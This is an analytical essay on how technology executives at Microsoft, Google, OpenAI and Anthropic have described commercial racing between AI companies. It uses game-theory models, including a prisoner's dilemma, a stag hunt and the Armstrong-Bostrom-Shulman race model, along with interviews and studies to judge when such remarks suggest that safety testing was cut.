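# What technology executives have admitted about commercial racing between AI companies

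## What counts as an admission of racing

Frontier AI companies build the most capable general AI models. The main American ones are OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude), Google (Gemini), Meta (Meta AI) and xAI (Grok), which belongs to the rocket company SpaceX. Their leaders usually cite safety, public benefit or competition with China to explain their decisions. Occasionally one of them says that a commercial rival is driving their company's work. Such remarks were rare in 2023, when Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said he wanted people to know that Microsoft had made Google dance. By September 2026 the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI were publicly arguing for slower development while their companies kept competing, as Umoh reported in *AI leaders are warning the race is dangerous* (2026).

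These remarks are evidence of very different things. "We want to win" and "we skipped the tests" are both, loosely, admissions of racing, but only the second should worry a regulator.

### Who competes with whom, and for what

Nadella's remark concerned web search, where Google dominates and Microsoft's Bing is the challenger. Chatbots are a separate contest. ChatGPT reached a billion weekly users in under four years (The News in Data, *ChatGPT reached a billion weekly users in under four years*), but *ChatGPT market share falls below 50% for first time* (Hale, 2026) reported in June that Gemini was gaining on it.

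Business customers matter most to Anthropic. City AM's *Anthropic files for IPO as race with OpenAI heats up* estimates that about 80% of its revenue comes from business products, and Fortune (2026) put that revenue at an annual rate of $47 billion in May. Anthropic also competes for investors. When it filed in June 2026 to sell shares to the public, Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s First-Mover IPO Edge Set to Widen Lead Over OpenAI* (2026) described the prize as early access to chips, data centers and talent, so the contest for investors is also a contest for staff and computing power.

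The rivals are usually also one another's investors, suppliers or customers. Microsoft held about 27% of OpenAI's for-profit company, a stake worth roughly $135 billion, after OpenAI's October 2025 restructuring. It remains OpenAI's primary cloud partner under the agreement that OpenAI (2026) published in April. Microsoft has also promised up to $5 billion to Anthropic, according to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*, and Anthropic rents computing power from xAI, which PitchBook (2026) calls a direct competitor. So a Microsoft executive who praises OpenAI's speed is partly promoting Microsoft's own investment.

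### Rivalry, timing and safety

Three claims need separate names. The quotations here are invented.

- An admission of rivalry is a statement that the company is competing with a named or obvious commercial rival: "We want every customer they have."
- An admission about timing is a statement that a rival's move changed when or how fast the company released something: "We planned to launch in June and went in March, because they had announced theirs."
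- An admission about safety is a statement that competition led the company to reduce testing or safeguards, or to reserve the right to reduce them: "The testers got one week instead of six, because the other lab was about to ship."

In most industries, the remark about customers would not imply the one about testers. Drug companies compete hard to reach the market early, but they generally do not race to the bottom on safety. In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, all then at OpenAI, attribute this mainly to regulation, liability and market forces, which make a drug company bear the cost of its own failures. Customers who can tell a safe product from a dangerous one will pay more for the safe one. Being first may also be worth little, since a later entrant can copy the leader's research and learn from its mistakes.

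Askell and colleagues nevertheless thought these protections were weaker in AI. Buyers can hardly judge how safe a complex model is. Many of the people it might harm never bought it, and a large enough accident would cost more than any company could pay. Competition therefore gives a company a motive to cut safety work, and whether it does depends on what else it stands to lose.

An admission that a company released a model sooner comes closer to counting as an admission of racing, but it doesn't show that the company cut testing unless someone explains how it saved the time. A company can save three months by dropping features, moving engineers from another product, or releasing a model that had already passed its tests and was waiting for a marketing slot.

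### How two careful companies end up testing too little

Suppose two companies, A and B, are about to launch competing models into a market worth $100 million. Each chooses long or short pre-release testing, which checks a model for dangerous abilities and failures before the public can use it. If both choose the same length, they launch together and take $50 million each. If only one chooses short testing, it launches first and takes $80 million, leaving $20 million for the other.

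Long testing catches every serious fault. Short testing leaves a 10% chance of an accident that costs each company 200, including the one that did nothing wrong, because customers and regulators turn against the whole industry. Every short test therefore costs each company 20 on average.

| | B tests long | B tests short |
|---|---|---|
| A tests long | A earns 50, B earns 50 | A earns 0, B earns 60 |
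| A tests short | A earns 60, B earns 0 | A earns 10, B earns 10 |

If B tests long, A earns 50 by testing long and 60 by testing short. If B tests short, A earns nothing by testing long and 10 by testing short. A therefore earns more by testing short whatever B does, and the same is true for B, so both test short and earn 10 each instead of 50. Neither company is reckless, and both would prefer that they both test long. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

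Launching first gains A an extra 30, while A's expected loss from the added accident risk is only 20, because B bears the other 20. If a court made the company at fault cover both companies' losses, A's expected loss would rise to 40 and long testing would be the better choice. Long testing would also be better if launching first moved only 15 of the market instead of 30. In all three cases the companies are competing for the same 100, and an executive at either could truthfully say "we are trying to beat them", but they cut testing only in the first.

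In another variant, a rushed product puts off some buyers, so the early company takes only 65 while the late one still gets 20. A now earns 45 by testing short against a careful B, less than the 50 it would earn by testing long. Against a hasty B, A still does better by testing short (10 rather than 0). Each company will therefore test long if it believes the other will. This is a stag hunt, where a credible promise from the rival solves the problem, unlike in a prisoner's dilemma. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a collection of game-theory scenarios for testing AI models, treats races for capability as prisoner's dilemmas and the adoption of safe practices as a stag hunt. Executives who say "we would slow down if the others did" are in effect claiming that their own payoffs are those of a stag hunt, but outsiders cannot easily see those payoffs.

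### The Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman model

In the two-company example, everyone knows everything and safety has only two settings. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) relaxed both assumptions and became a standard starting point for models of AI races.

In their model, *n* teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a random capability *c*, with all values from 0 to µ equally likely, and then picks a safety level *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). Its score is *c* − *s*, so precautions slow it down, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. At *e* = 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. When µ is large, capability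 mostly decides the race, because dropping every precaution adds at most one point to a team's score.

The model assumes that teams settle into a Nash equilibrium, in which no team can do better by changing its own choice alone. When no team knows any capability, even its own, the calculation is short. Shaving safety by a small amount ε raises a team's chance of winning by ε/µ, and winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e*. Against that, the team would have won anyway with probability 1/*n*, and in that case it now runs an extra risk of ε. The gain and the cost balance at

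*s* = µ / (*e* × *n*),

with a ceiling of 1. More teams or more enmity mean less safety, and a larger µ means more.

Armstrong and colleagues then let the teams learn things. With enmity at its maximum of 1 and µ at 2, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| No capabilities at all | 0% | 60% |
| Its own capability only | 33% | 67% |
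| Every team's capability | 42% | 67% |

More knowledge means more danger in a close race, because teams are less careful when they can see how close they are. When all capabilities are public, the leading team goes only fast enough to stay ahead of the runner-up, and its safety level equals its lead divided by *e*. If *e* is 1, a lead of one point or more lets the team take every precaution, while a lead of 0.1 gives it a safety level of 0.1 and therefore a 90% chance of disaster.

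The model has exceptions to this result. Public knowledge can be safer than private knowledge when enmity and µ are both low. With two teams and both values at 0.5, the chance of disaster is about 67% when everyone's capability is public and 78% when each team knows only its own. Adding teams doesn't always increase the danger either. If teams know only their own capability and skill matters a great deal, a larger field makes it more likely that the winner is strong and therefore under less pressure.

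The finding also assumes that the best score wins for certain and takes everything, which fits the AI business badly. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, gave the weaker side some chance of winning. They found public knowledge of capabilities safer than private knowledge, except where small leads all but decide the race, because competitors who discover that they are far apart ease off. In Fudenberg and Koh (2026), *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, two companies can race or can practice pacing, which means deliberately slowing the growth of capabilities so that safety work can keep up. Secrecy makes pacing harder to sustain, because a company that can hide its newest models for a while can build a bigger lead before its rival reacts. Armstrong and colleagues' finding still holds in a narrower form: knowing that a rival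 is close is dangerous when first place is worth far more than second.

Later work supports the broader link between contests and speed. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) describes a scenario in which three racing companies cross the most dangerous stretch of development in 18 months, compared with 69 months under a common rule. But Gan took the 18 months from an existing scenario and tuned the strength of the contest until the companies raced at an assumed speed, so the gap illustrates how a contest could speed up development and is not a measurement of real companies.

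*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) reports an experiment in which 338 participants, playing in pairs, repeatedly chose between safe development and unsafe development, which was faster and paid better but raised their own risk of a setback. Neither raising the maximum risk from 60% to 90% nor a participant's general taste for risk made a significant difference to these choices. The best predictor of an unsafe choice was that the opponent had just made one. Falling behind also seemed to make unsafe choices more likely, but that effect was statistically significant in only some versions of the analysis, and the researchers had not planned the test for either effect in advance. The participants were not running companies, but their behavior fits the pattern that an admission about timing describes, in which the speaker's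 company responds to a rival's move.

### Three questions for every statement

The meaning of an admission depends partly on its audience. A chief executive on a podcast is addressing customers and investors as well as the host. An executive writing a memo to staff has a smaller audience and so less reason to flatter the company, but a manager who wants people to work weekends has a strong reason to make a competitor look frightening. The same is true of a manager who declares a code red, as both Google and OpenAI have done. A code red is an internal emergency declaration that moves staff and money to meet a competitive threat. A witness who lies under oath risks a perjury charge.

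One test of an admission is what the speaker stood to gain from it. American courts use a version of this test. They normally exclude hearsay, but *Rule 804. Exceptions* lets a judge admit an absent person's words if they were "so contrary to the declarant's proprietary or pecuniary interest" that a reasonable person would have said them only if they believed them true. The same reasoning applies to executives. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a chief executive would boast of rattling a competitor 90% of the time when it was true and 60% of the time when it was false. A listener who started at even odds should be only 60% sure the boast is true. Suppose the same executive would confess to cutting tests 10% of the time when it was true and 1% of the time when it was false, because a confession invites lawsuits and frightens customers. The listener, again starting at even odds, should be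 about 91% sure the confession is true. Confessions are more informative than boasts largely because they are rarer.

A leader's warning that the race is dangerous can serve their company even when it sounds like a statement against its interests, because it can help to recruit worried researchers or to win rules that bind competitors too. Fudenberg and Koh mention critics who expect government intervention mainly to protect the leading companies. Promising to slow down also requires no immediate sacrifice. CSET, a policy research center at Georgetown University, reserves the term "costly signal" for statements and actions that would bring the sender political, reputational or financial harm if they backed out. A promise to slow down if everyone else does carries no such risk until the others slow down.

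Rule 804 requires corroboration when a party to a criminal case relies on a statement that exposes the absent speaker to prosecution, and checking admissions is sensible outside court too. An admission of rivalry barely needs checking, since market shares and sales pitches are public. Admissions about timing are harder to check because, although launch dates are easy to find, the dates a company originally planned are usually in internal schedules that outsiders see only through a leak or a lawsuit. For admissions about safety, the usual public evidence is the system card (Google calls it a model card), in which a company reports a model's test results and known risks. It can show which tests the company ran, and sometimes how long the testers had, but seldom how long they would have had if no competitor had been about to launch.

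## How the companies usually explain their decisions

On February 7, 2023, Microsoft added a chatbot that ran on OpenAI's technology to its search engine, Bing. Microsoft's CEO, Satya Nadella, explained the launch by saying that developers had to build AI "with human preferences and societal norms" and could do that only "out in the world", not in a lab (O'Brien, 2023, *Microsoft CEO says it's important for AI to have 'human preferences'*). Microsoft opened a limited preview the same day and planned to reach millions of people within weeks.

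This is a sensible reason to release a product eventually, since nobody can predict everything that millions of people will type into a chatbot, but it doesn't explain the hurry. Google had announced its own chatbot, Bard, a day earlier and was at first giving it only to "trusted testers", who would also be using it outside the lab. Nadella didn't mention Google in his remark about norms, although Bing trailed far behind it and the chatbot offered Microsoft a rare head start.

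The other companies' standard explanations do mention competition, but the competitor is usually hypothetical, foreign or unnamed.

### OpenAI's promise to stop competing

OpenAI was still a nonprofit research company in 2018, when it wrote its Charter, a page of principles. Its goal was artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defined as systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. In the Charter, OpenAI worried that the last stage of developing AGI might become "a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions". It promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with that project and start helping it. The promise would typically apply once the other project had a better-than-even chance of succeeding within two years.

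In Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model, this clause is a promise to set enmity to zero. A team that thinks a rival's success is as good as its own gains nothing by cutting safety to win. If OpenAI could be held to it, the clause would be about as strong a commitment against racing as a company can make. But OpenAI alone judges whether a rival is value-aligned, safety-conscious and close enough to building AGI, and a company that wants to keep going can decide that any rival fails one of these tests. The clause also applies only late in AGI development. Until then, the Charter commits OpenAI to staying "on the cutting edge of AI capabilities", because it says policy and safety advocacy alone would not be enough.

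In April of the same year, OpenAI's communications director told a House subcommittee that progress on ethics, jobs and the measurement of AI would help the US remain "a globally competitive place to invent and apply AI" (Clark, 2018). The competitors in this testimony are other countries rather than the other projects mentioned in the Charter.

OpenAI's 2023 strategy statement *Planning for AGI and beyond* cites the Charter clause as one way the company had aligned its incentives with a good outcome. Another was a cap on shareholders' returns, so that OpenAI would not chase unlimited profit and "risk deploying something potentially catastrophically dangerous". This comes close to an admission about safety, since OpenAI concedes that money could push it into a dangerous release. However, the company presented the temptation as one it had already dealt with, and it named no rival.

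After OpenAI restructured as a for-profit business, Fortune (2026) reported that the mission statement in the company's latest tax filing no longer included the word "safely". The mission in OpenAI's Charter, to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity, doesn't include the word either, so the new filing may simply match that older text.

### "If others aren't doing that"

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks, published an open letter asking all AI labs to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. OpenAI had released GPT-4, its newest model, that same month. The signatories described an "out-of-control race" between the labs.

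*Google CEO won't commit to pausing A.I. development after experts warn* (Mollman, 2023) reports an exchange with Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, on the *Hard Fork* podcast. Asked why he couldn't just email his engineers and tell them to stop, Pichai replied, "But if others aren't doing that, so what does that mean?" He saw no effective way to pause without government involvement.

This is franker than most official statements, because Pichai concedes that what Google does depends on what its competitors do. Whether he was admitting to a rivalry depends on whom he meant by "others". OpenAI is the obvious candidate, but his wording could refer to anyone. His answer also implies that the companies are in a prisoner's dilemma rather than a stag hunt, because he was asking for enforcement and not just a promise. The signatories had also asked for enforcement, saying that governments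 should impose a moratorium if the labs could not agree quickly. Pichai gave the lack of government action as his reason for not pausing, though he supported regulation but not a moratorium.

OpenAI had taken a similar position a month earlier, writing that "at some point" the most advanced developers might need to agree to limit how fast they increased the computing power for new models. The signatories replied that this point had already come.

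In more formal settings, Pichai pairs responsibility with innovation, though his emphasis has shifted toward innovation. *Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine* (Pérez-Urbina, 2025) compares two of Pichai's articles. In 2020, he wrote that good regulation would consider safety, explainability, fairness and accountability. In 2025, he wrote that successful policy would address risks "without stymying innovation", and neither sentence mentions a competitor.

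Meta has mostly done without a safety message, and a company that denies the danger of AI has no need to explain why it is rushing to build it. According to company notes from the Future of Life Institute (2025), Meta's leaders rarely address extreme risks, and Yann LeCun, its chief AI scientist at the time, called the idea that AI threatens human existence "complete B.S."

### Anthropic's race to the top

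Anthropic argues that competition can spread safety practices, which it calls a "race to the top." In its account, when a company with strong models and many customers adopts a safeguard, its competitors come under pressure to copy it. In his 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, calls it a "no-brainer" to take voluntary safety measures and encourage other companies to follow. In another essay that year, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he is encouraged that Anthropic's peers have come around to policies Anthropic had advocated for years.

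The idea can work even if every company is selfish. In the prisoner's dilemma described earlier, short testing pays each company $10 million more than long testing, whatever the other does. Suppose that when only one company tests long, some of the other's customers switch to it. If they bring more than $10 million of business, long testing becomes the better choice for each company, whatever the other does. But customers have to care which company tested more and be able to tell, which Askell and colleagues doubted.

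The phrase leaves out Anthropic's own effect on the speed of the race. Its example influences other companies only if its models are among the best, and every strong model it releases also gives OpenAI or Google a reason to hurry. Companies can also copy one another's lower standards, and some safety frameworks let a company relax its safeguards if a competitor releases a dangerous model without similar safeguards. Amodei has since written in favor of pacing, which would make little sense if competition reliably raised standards by itself.

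### The China argument

The most common explanation is competition with China. Companies argue that the US and China are racing to build the most powerful AI, that the winner will gain lasting military and economic power, and that anything that slows American companies therefore helps China.

Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* reports that in 2017 Sam Altman, now OpenAI's chief executive, warned American intelligence officers of a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said OpenAI would need billions of dollars of public money to compete. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. In its 2025 comments on the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times and in every policy proposal, including the one for looser copyright rules on training data.

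Companies and investors have also used this argument to oppose pre-release testing. In 2024 California considered SB 1047, a bill that would have required safety tests before the release of powerful models. A campaign website funded by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz warned that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI".

Google and Anthropic talk about democracies more than about America. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) quotes a February 2025 post in which Google executives wrote that "democracies should lead", as the company was dropping a 2018 pledge not to use AI for weapons. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares a country three years behind in AI to medieval swordsmen facing an army of Second World War Marines. He wants tighter limits on advanced chip exports to China, where Anthropic has competitors. Nvidia, which sells the chips, says America wins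 by sharing its technology with the world.

The pattern continued in July 2026. Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026) describes how Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, gathered support from Meta, Microsoft, Google and OpenAI for a letter on open models and American leadership. Three days later Amodei called for mandatory safety testing and tighter controls on chips. Both men may be entirely sincere, but each argued for the policy that suits his business, so it is hard to tell from their arguments why they hold these positions.

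It is also unclear whether the race with China exists as American executives describe it. According to Transformer, China's main AI strategy doesn't mention AGI and concentrates on spreading AI through the economy. The Chinese developer Zhipu had raised about $2 billion, while Microsoft alone had put $13 billion into OpenAI. But the heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have all said that they want to build AGI, and in January 2025 DeepSeek's R1 model persuaded many in Washington that the contest was close. Chinese companies are real competitors, even if the Chinese government isn't racing in the way American executives say. A passage quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes the actual race to AGI as mainly between American companies.

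The China argument does little to explain the race among American companies. If only the American lead mattered, it would make no difference whether OpenAI or Anthropic had the best model, and a company that fell behind could lend its engineers to the leader, much as OpenAI promised in its Charter. Launching two weeks before Google does not, by itself, put America two weeks further ahead of China. The best reply is that rivalry at home speeds up every company, which benefits the country. That may well be true, but an executive who gives this reply is admitting that American companies are racing each other.

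Talk of a race may also be harmful in itself. *An AI race for strategic advantage* (Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2018) considers the risks of both the race narrative and an actual race, including corner-cutting on safety and a greater chance of conflict. It accepts that such talk partly reflected real changes, such as companies competing for a small pool of researchers.

The stag hunt described earlier shows how words alone could do this. With those payoffs, a company should test long only if it thinks its rival is more than two-thirds likely to do the same. If speeches about the race lower its estimate from 80% to 60%, it does better by testing short, even though the market and the technology haven't changed. An executive who describes the race to warn against it could have the same effect.

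There is some anecdotal evidence of the effect between countries. Samm Sacks, a senior fellow at the think tank New America, was at an AI conference in Shanghai in 2025 when the American AI Action Plan came out. The plan opens by describing a race for "global dominance". Sacks told Transformer that one Chinese participant said this made life very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails.

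### What researchers have counted

No recent study of AI leaders' language measures how often those leaders name competition between companies as a risk. Pérez-Urbina's study comes closest in its choice of speakers. He started with a list of 19 powerful executives and investors and selected 14 texts that seven of them published between 2017 and 2025. He coded each sentence for excessive trust in technology and for how the writer handled concerns about AI. Thirteen of the 14 texts acknowledge a risk, and in all 13 the writer then justifies it, plays it down or proposes a way to manage it. Pérez-Urbina had no code for competition, and he left out podcasts, interviews and short posts, where unguarded remarks like Nadella's about making Google dance are most likely to turn up.

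*Competing Visions of Ethical AI* (Wilfley, Ai and Sanfilippo, 2026) counts words in 424 articles published on OpenAI's website from December 2015 to July 2025. In the 2024 articles, "safe" and its variants appear 687 times, "risk" 386 times and "ethics" seven times. The paper gives yearly figures for nine terms, which don't include competition or racing. The counts need careful interpretation because they are raw totals, which rise when OpenAI publishes more, and because some words have technical meanings. "Policy" peaked at 143 in 2017, mainly because it is a technical term in reinforcement learning, a method of training AI by reward.

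The closest study of testimony is Leach's *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026), which groups statements from six Senate hearings on AI in 2023 and 2024 by theme. Witnesses and senators repeatedly described AI as hugely beneficial, inevitable and a matter of national values. Leach gives examples of each theme but no counts. Her clearest example of anyone describing a commercial race comes from a senator, Richard Blumenthal, who compared the industry to a gold rush with no rules and few law enforcers. *Why They Disagree* (2025) analyzes arguments about AI risk on Lex Fridman's podcast, but covers only those about human extinction, jobs and relationships.

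Studies of corporate disclosures sometimes include a category for competition. In *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?* (2025), two researchers labeled sentences about AI in American companies' annual reports as legal, competitive, reputational or societal risks. They agreed least often about competitive risks, giving the same label 82% of the time, for a score of 0.60 on a scale where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. A company that warns shareholders about competition usually means that its sales may suffer if somebody else builds a better product, not that competition may make its own product unsafe.

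*Unmitigated?* (2026) reports that 62% of the world's 1,000 largest companies acknowledge no AI risks, although developers of general-purpose AI acknowledged more risks than other companies did.

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, defines competitive dynamics as a separate risk in which developers or states race for advantage and become more likely to release unsafe systems. Researchers could use this definition to check a few hundred interviews and posts, sentence by sentence, for admissions of such racing. Until they do, the claim that these admissions are rare rests on impressions and collected examples.

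### Does commercial success make AI safer?

The companies answer suspicions about their motives by arguing that profit and safety support each other. They make three main arguments. The first is that safety researchers need the strongest models. In *Planning for AGI and beyond*, OpenAI says its best safety work has come from working with its most capable models, and only a company with a great deal of money can train those. The second, which Altman made to the Senate, is that gradual releases give people time to adapt, whereas the alternative is to build a very powerful system in secret and release it all at once. The third is that safe products sell. Pérez-Urbina quotes a 2022 book by the investor Hemant Taneja and Kevin Maney, who predict that companies whose technology avoids harmful consequences "will win in the years to come".

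Each of these explanations has some merit. Researchers can't study the failures of a model that nobody has built, and a chatbot that embarrasses its users will lose some of them. But as Leach points out, Altman presents a false choice, since a company can also build more slowly or not build a system at all. Researchers' need for access to strong models also doesn't require a company to release them before its competitors do.

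The arguments are also hard to counter. *The Compulsory Imaginary* (2026) finds that Altman and Amodei both claim in essays that AGI is inevitable and that their companies are indispensable to making it go well. Anyone who accepts both claims will always see a rival's progress as a reason to speed up rather than stop.

Readers can't tell from a company's statements whether it wants market leadership for the sake of safety or for the money, because it would publish much the same essays in either case. OpenAI once suggested something measurable when it wrote that the ratio of safety progress to capability progress must increase, but it gave no units for either.

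Wilfley and colleagues call for research that compares what companies say with their technical practice. The most useful cases would be those where safety and sales conflict, such as when a launch date arrives before the tests are finished.

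## Interviews and public posts, from Nadella's taunt to Google onward

A few hours after Microsoft launched its new Bing in February 2023, Nadella gave an interview to Nilay Patel, editor-in-chief of the technology site The Verge. The transcript, *Microsoft thinks AI can beat Google at search*, is friendlier than its famous line suggests. Patel said Microsoft and Google had enjoyed a fairly calm period and asked whether attacking Google's most important product would change their relationship.

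Nadella said that he admired Google and respected Pichai and his team. He then said "We competed today", and that he had been waiting 20 years for it. He called Google still "the 800-pound gorilla" in search and hoped that Microsoft's innovation would make it "want to come out and show that they can dance". He added, "I want people to know that we made them dance". Three days later, that last remark appeared without the compliments in the headline of Bove's *Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella says he hopes Google is ready to compete* (2023).

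This is a very clear admission of rivalry, since Nadella names the competitor and says he wants to provoke it, but he does not admit that rivalry determined the timing. Patel then asked how he had known the product was ready. Nadella answered that he had tried OpenAI's raw model in the summer of 2022, asked it to translate the poet Rumi into Urdu and then English, and decided that it would change search. That was months before ChatGPT came out, so by his account the project did not begin as a reply to anyone. His account doesn't explain why Microsoft launched in February. Bass (2023), in *Microsoft just unveiled its big play for A.I*, gave a motive on launch day, writing that Microsoft wanted to gain ground on Google by being first to offer conversational answers.

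Nadella also didn't mention cutting safety work in that remark. When Patel raised safety earlier in the interview, Nadella listed principles that Microsoft had followed since 2016, people in the loop during training, care over the training data, and filters for harmful or biased output. He didn't say how long anyone had tested the chatbot, and its behavior in its first weeks is better evidence on that point than anything in the interview.

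### What Microsoft hoped to win

Patel suggested that Microsoft's search business already brought in about $11 billion a year, and Nadella replied, "Something like that." He gave no revenue target, saying that all he wanted each day was "a few users and a little bit more gross margin", meaning the revenue left after the direct costs of providing the service. The Decoder reported that, under oath later that year, he called his optimism "exuberance" over perhaps turning a 3% market share into 3.5%. If revenue rose in proportion to share, the extra half point would add a sixth, or roughly $1.8 billion a year.

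Patel pointed out that an AI answer takes more computing power than an ordinary search, which makes it more expensive. Nadella was delighted by the comparison, because Microsoft could start a new race in which every user it gained brought extra profit while "someone else has to play to protect it all".

A rough calculation shows what he meant. By late 2025 Google was handling about 10 million searches a minute, or more than 5 trillion a year, according to Stanford's president, Jonathan Levin, who interviewed Google's co-founder on stage in *Google Origins and AI Futures* (Brin, 2025). If an AI answer cost a tenth of a cent more than a list of links (an invented figure), adding one to every search would cost Google over $5 billion a year to keep the users it already had. Microsoft would pay the same extra tenth of a cent on far fewer searches, and many of its new users would come from Google.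 Nadella therefore had a good business reason to want Google to add AI answers, even if Google did it well.

### Google's replies

Patel asked Pichai about Nadella's remark in May 2023, the day after Google announced AI features across its products. In Decoder's *Google’s Sundar Pichai talks Search, AI, and dancing with Microsoft* (2023), Pichai guesses that Nadella said it partly so that Patel would ask him about it. He says Google had begun work on its AI search feature the year before. He describes the "signal" as the chance to improve search and the need for Google to get it right, and says "the rest is noise to me".

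He gave much the same answer to Bloomberg the next month, adding, "It's all part of the game," as Fortune (2023) reported. A year later, Bloomberg's *Google’s Sundar Pichai Lays Out His AI Roadmap* (2024) reported that he was still trying not to "play to someone else's dance music". By May 2025 he was joking about it, saying of the heads of rival companies that "only one of them has invited me to a dance", according to Fortune (2025).

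All of these denials that Microsoft set Google's pace are weaker than they sound. Pichai's evidence is that work on AI search started in 2022. Nadella had defended Bing the same way, citing the same year. But a project's starting date doesn't show when the company would have launched it if a competitor had stayed quiet. Two months earlier, on *Hard Fork*, Pichai had also said that Google could hardly pause if others didn't, which is hard to reconcile with treating the others as noise.

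For Pichai, getting it right meant different things for different products. In the *Decoder* interview, he said that Google Search must never invent a Tylenol dose for a three-year-old, but that a mistake in a poem was tolerable. He also volunteered that Bard had sent him to a web address that didn't exist when he was looking for some products. Google was making Bard more widely available at the time, and he called it a "sandbox" in which Google could push the technology "in an unconstrained way", by which he probably meant free of the search page's format rather than free of safety limits. Google had therefore kept a high standard for Search, which earned its money, and accepted a lower one for Bard, which competed with ChatGPT. The word "deliberate" fits the decision about Search better than the one about Bard, though the lower standard may have been reasonable and doesn't show that anyone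 shortened a test.

### Why Google held its chatbot back

Google had a chatbot, LaMDA, before ChatGPT existed. When Google showed it in public, LaMDA played the dwarf planet Pluto. Pichai told Patel that Google had restricted it to this role "from a safety standpoint".

In October 2025, Pichai told the audience at Dreamforce, a conference run by the software company Salesforce, "Credit to OpenAI, they put it out first", according to NDTV's *We Were Working On Chatbot Too*. He said Google's version "still had a lot of issues" and releasing it then would have carried a lot of risk. He also said Google faced a greater "reputational risk" than OpenAI, according to City AM's *Google boss Pichai admits OpenAI won the first round*. He said he was excited when ChatGPT came out because "I knew the window had shifted".

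That last phrase is the closest Pichai comes to an admission about timing. He had judged a public chatbot too risky, but Google announced Bard a little over two months after a rival released one. That is not long to fix "a lot of issues". In 2023 he had told Patel that users had changed and were now ready for a technology with known faults.

The earlier two-company example can show how this might work. In it, launching first was worth $30 million, and a short test added a 10% chance of an accident that cost each company $200 million. Suppose the accident would cost an incumbent $400 million, because it has an old and trusted business to damage, and the challenger still only $200 million. The incumbent's expected loss from a short test is now $40 million, more than the $30 million it stands to gain, so it runs a long test whatever the challenger does. The challenger still runs a short one.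 Then the challenger's faulty product becomes a hit, and the incumbent learns that customers forgive this kind of fault. It lowers its estimate of the damage to $200 million, which reduces its expected loss to $20 million, so it runs a short test too.

This could happen without anyone panicking or breaking a rule. Whether it was bad depends on why Google's estimate of the risk fell. If Google had overestimated the harm a chatbot could do, ChatGPT's release corrected that mistake. But a company's reputation can survive faults that hurt people, particularly people who aren't its customers. If that is why the estimate fell, the chatbot was still as dangerous as before.

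Pichai's recollection also has a more innocent reading. "In a different world," he said, Google would probably have launched its own chatbot "maybe a few months down the line". He didn't say which month he was counting from, but if it was November 2022, when ChatGPT appeared, then Google launched Bard roughly on that schedule anyway, and OpenAI had little effect on the date.

Patel had suggested a similar imbalance to Nadella in February 2023. He asked whether Microsoft, with so little of the search market, could take legal and regulatory risks over publishers' content that Google couldn't. "That's not how I come at it," Nadella replied, denying that Microsoft had less to lose. More than two years later, Google said that its own challenger had less to lose.

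Sergey Brin, who co-founded Google and returned to work on its Gemini models, was blunter than Pichai. At Stanford in December 2025, he said that Google "for sure messed up". In 2017 Google had published the paper on the transformer, the design behind modern chatbots, but Brin said it then failed to take the technology seriously or buy enough computing power. He said the company was also "too scared to bring it to people because chatbots say dumb things", while OpenAI "ran with it, which good for them". He described the field as "hugely competitive" among the top American and Chinese companies.

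Pichai presents the delay as prudence, while Brin lists it among the company's errors, along with underinvestment, though both may be describing the same meetings. Brin's version matters more for future decisions, because a company that sees its past caution as a mistake has a reason to be less cautious the next time its engineers build something impressive but unreliable. However, Brin was talking about chatbots that say silly things, not models that could help someone attack a power grid.

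### Altman's promise to bring releases forward

OpenAI's Sam Altman responded on X to DeepSeek's R1 model on the night of Monday, January 27, 2025. DeepSeek had released R1 a week earlier, and over the weekend its app had become the most popular free app in Apple's store. Altman called R1 impressive for the price, promised "much better models", and said it was "legit invigorating to have a new competitor! we will pull up some releases", as quoted in The Hill's *OpenAI’s Sam Altman calls DeepSeek model ‘impressive’*.

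Altman's remark is an admission about timing, which is rarer than a taunt like Nadella's. The Standard's *Sam Altman Praises DeepSeek R1 and Promises More From OpenAI* took "pull up" to mean that OpenAI would release some products sooner, which seems the only plausible reading. Altman also treated DeepSeek as an ordinary business rival with a good product at a low price, whereas OpenAI treated Chinese AI as a matter of national policy in its comments to the Trump administration on the AI Action Plan that same year.

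He softened the message in his next sentence. TweakTown's *OpenAI CEO calls DeepSeek R1 'impressive'* quotes him as saying that OpenAI was "mostly" excited to carry on with its research roadmap, so DeepSeek had changed some of the company's dates without changing its plan.

Altman didn't name the releases or give their original dates. BGR's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Responds To DeepSeek Hype* guessed that he meant o3, which OpenAI had already unveiled. Even if that guess is right, a launch soon after the post wouldn't show whether OpenAI had shortened any tests, or even whether it had changed the release date, since Altman could have been taking credit for a launch that was already scheduled.

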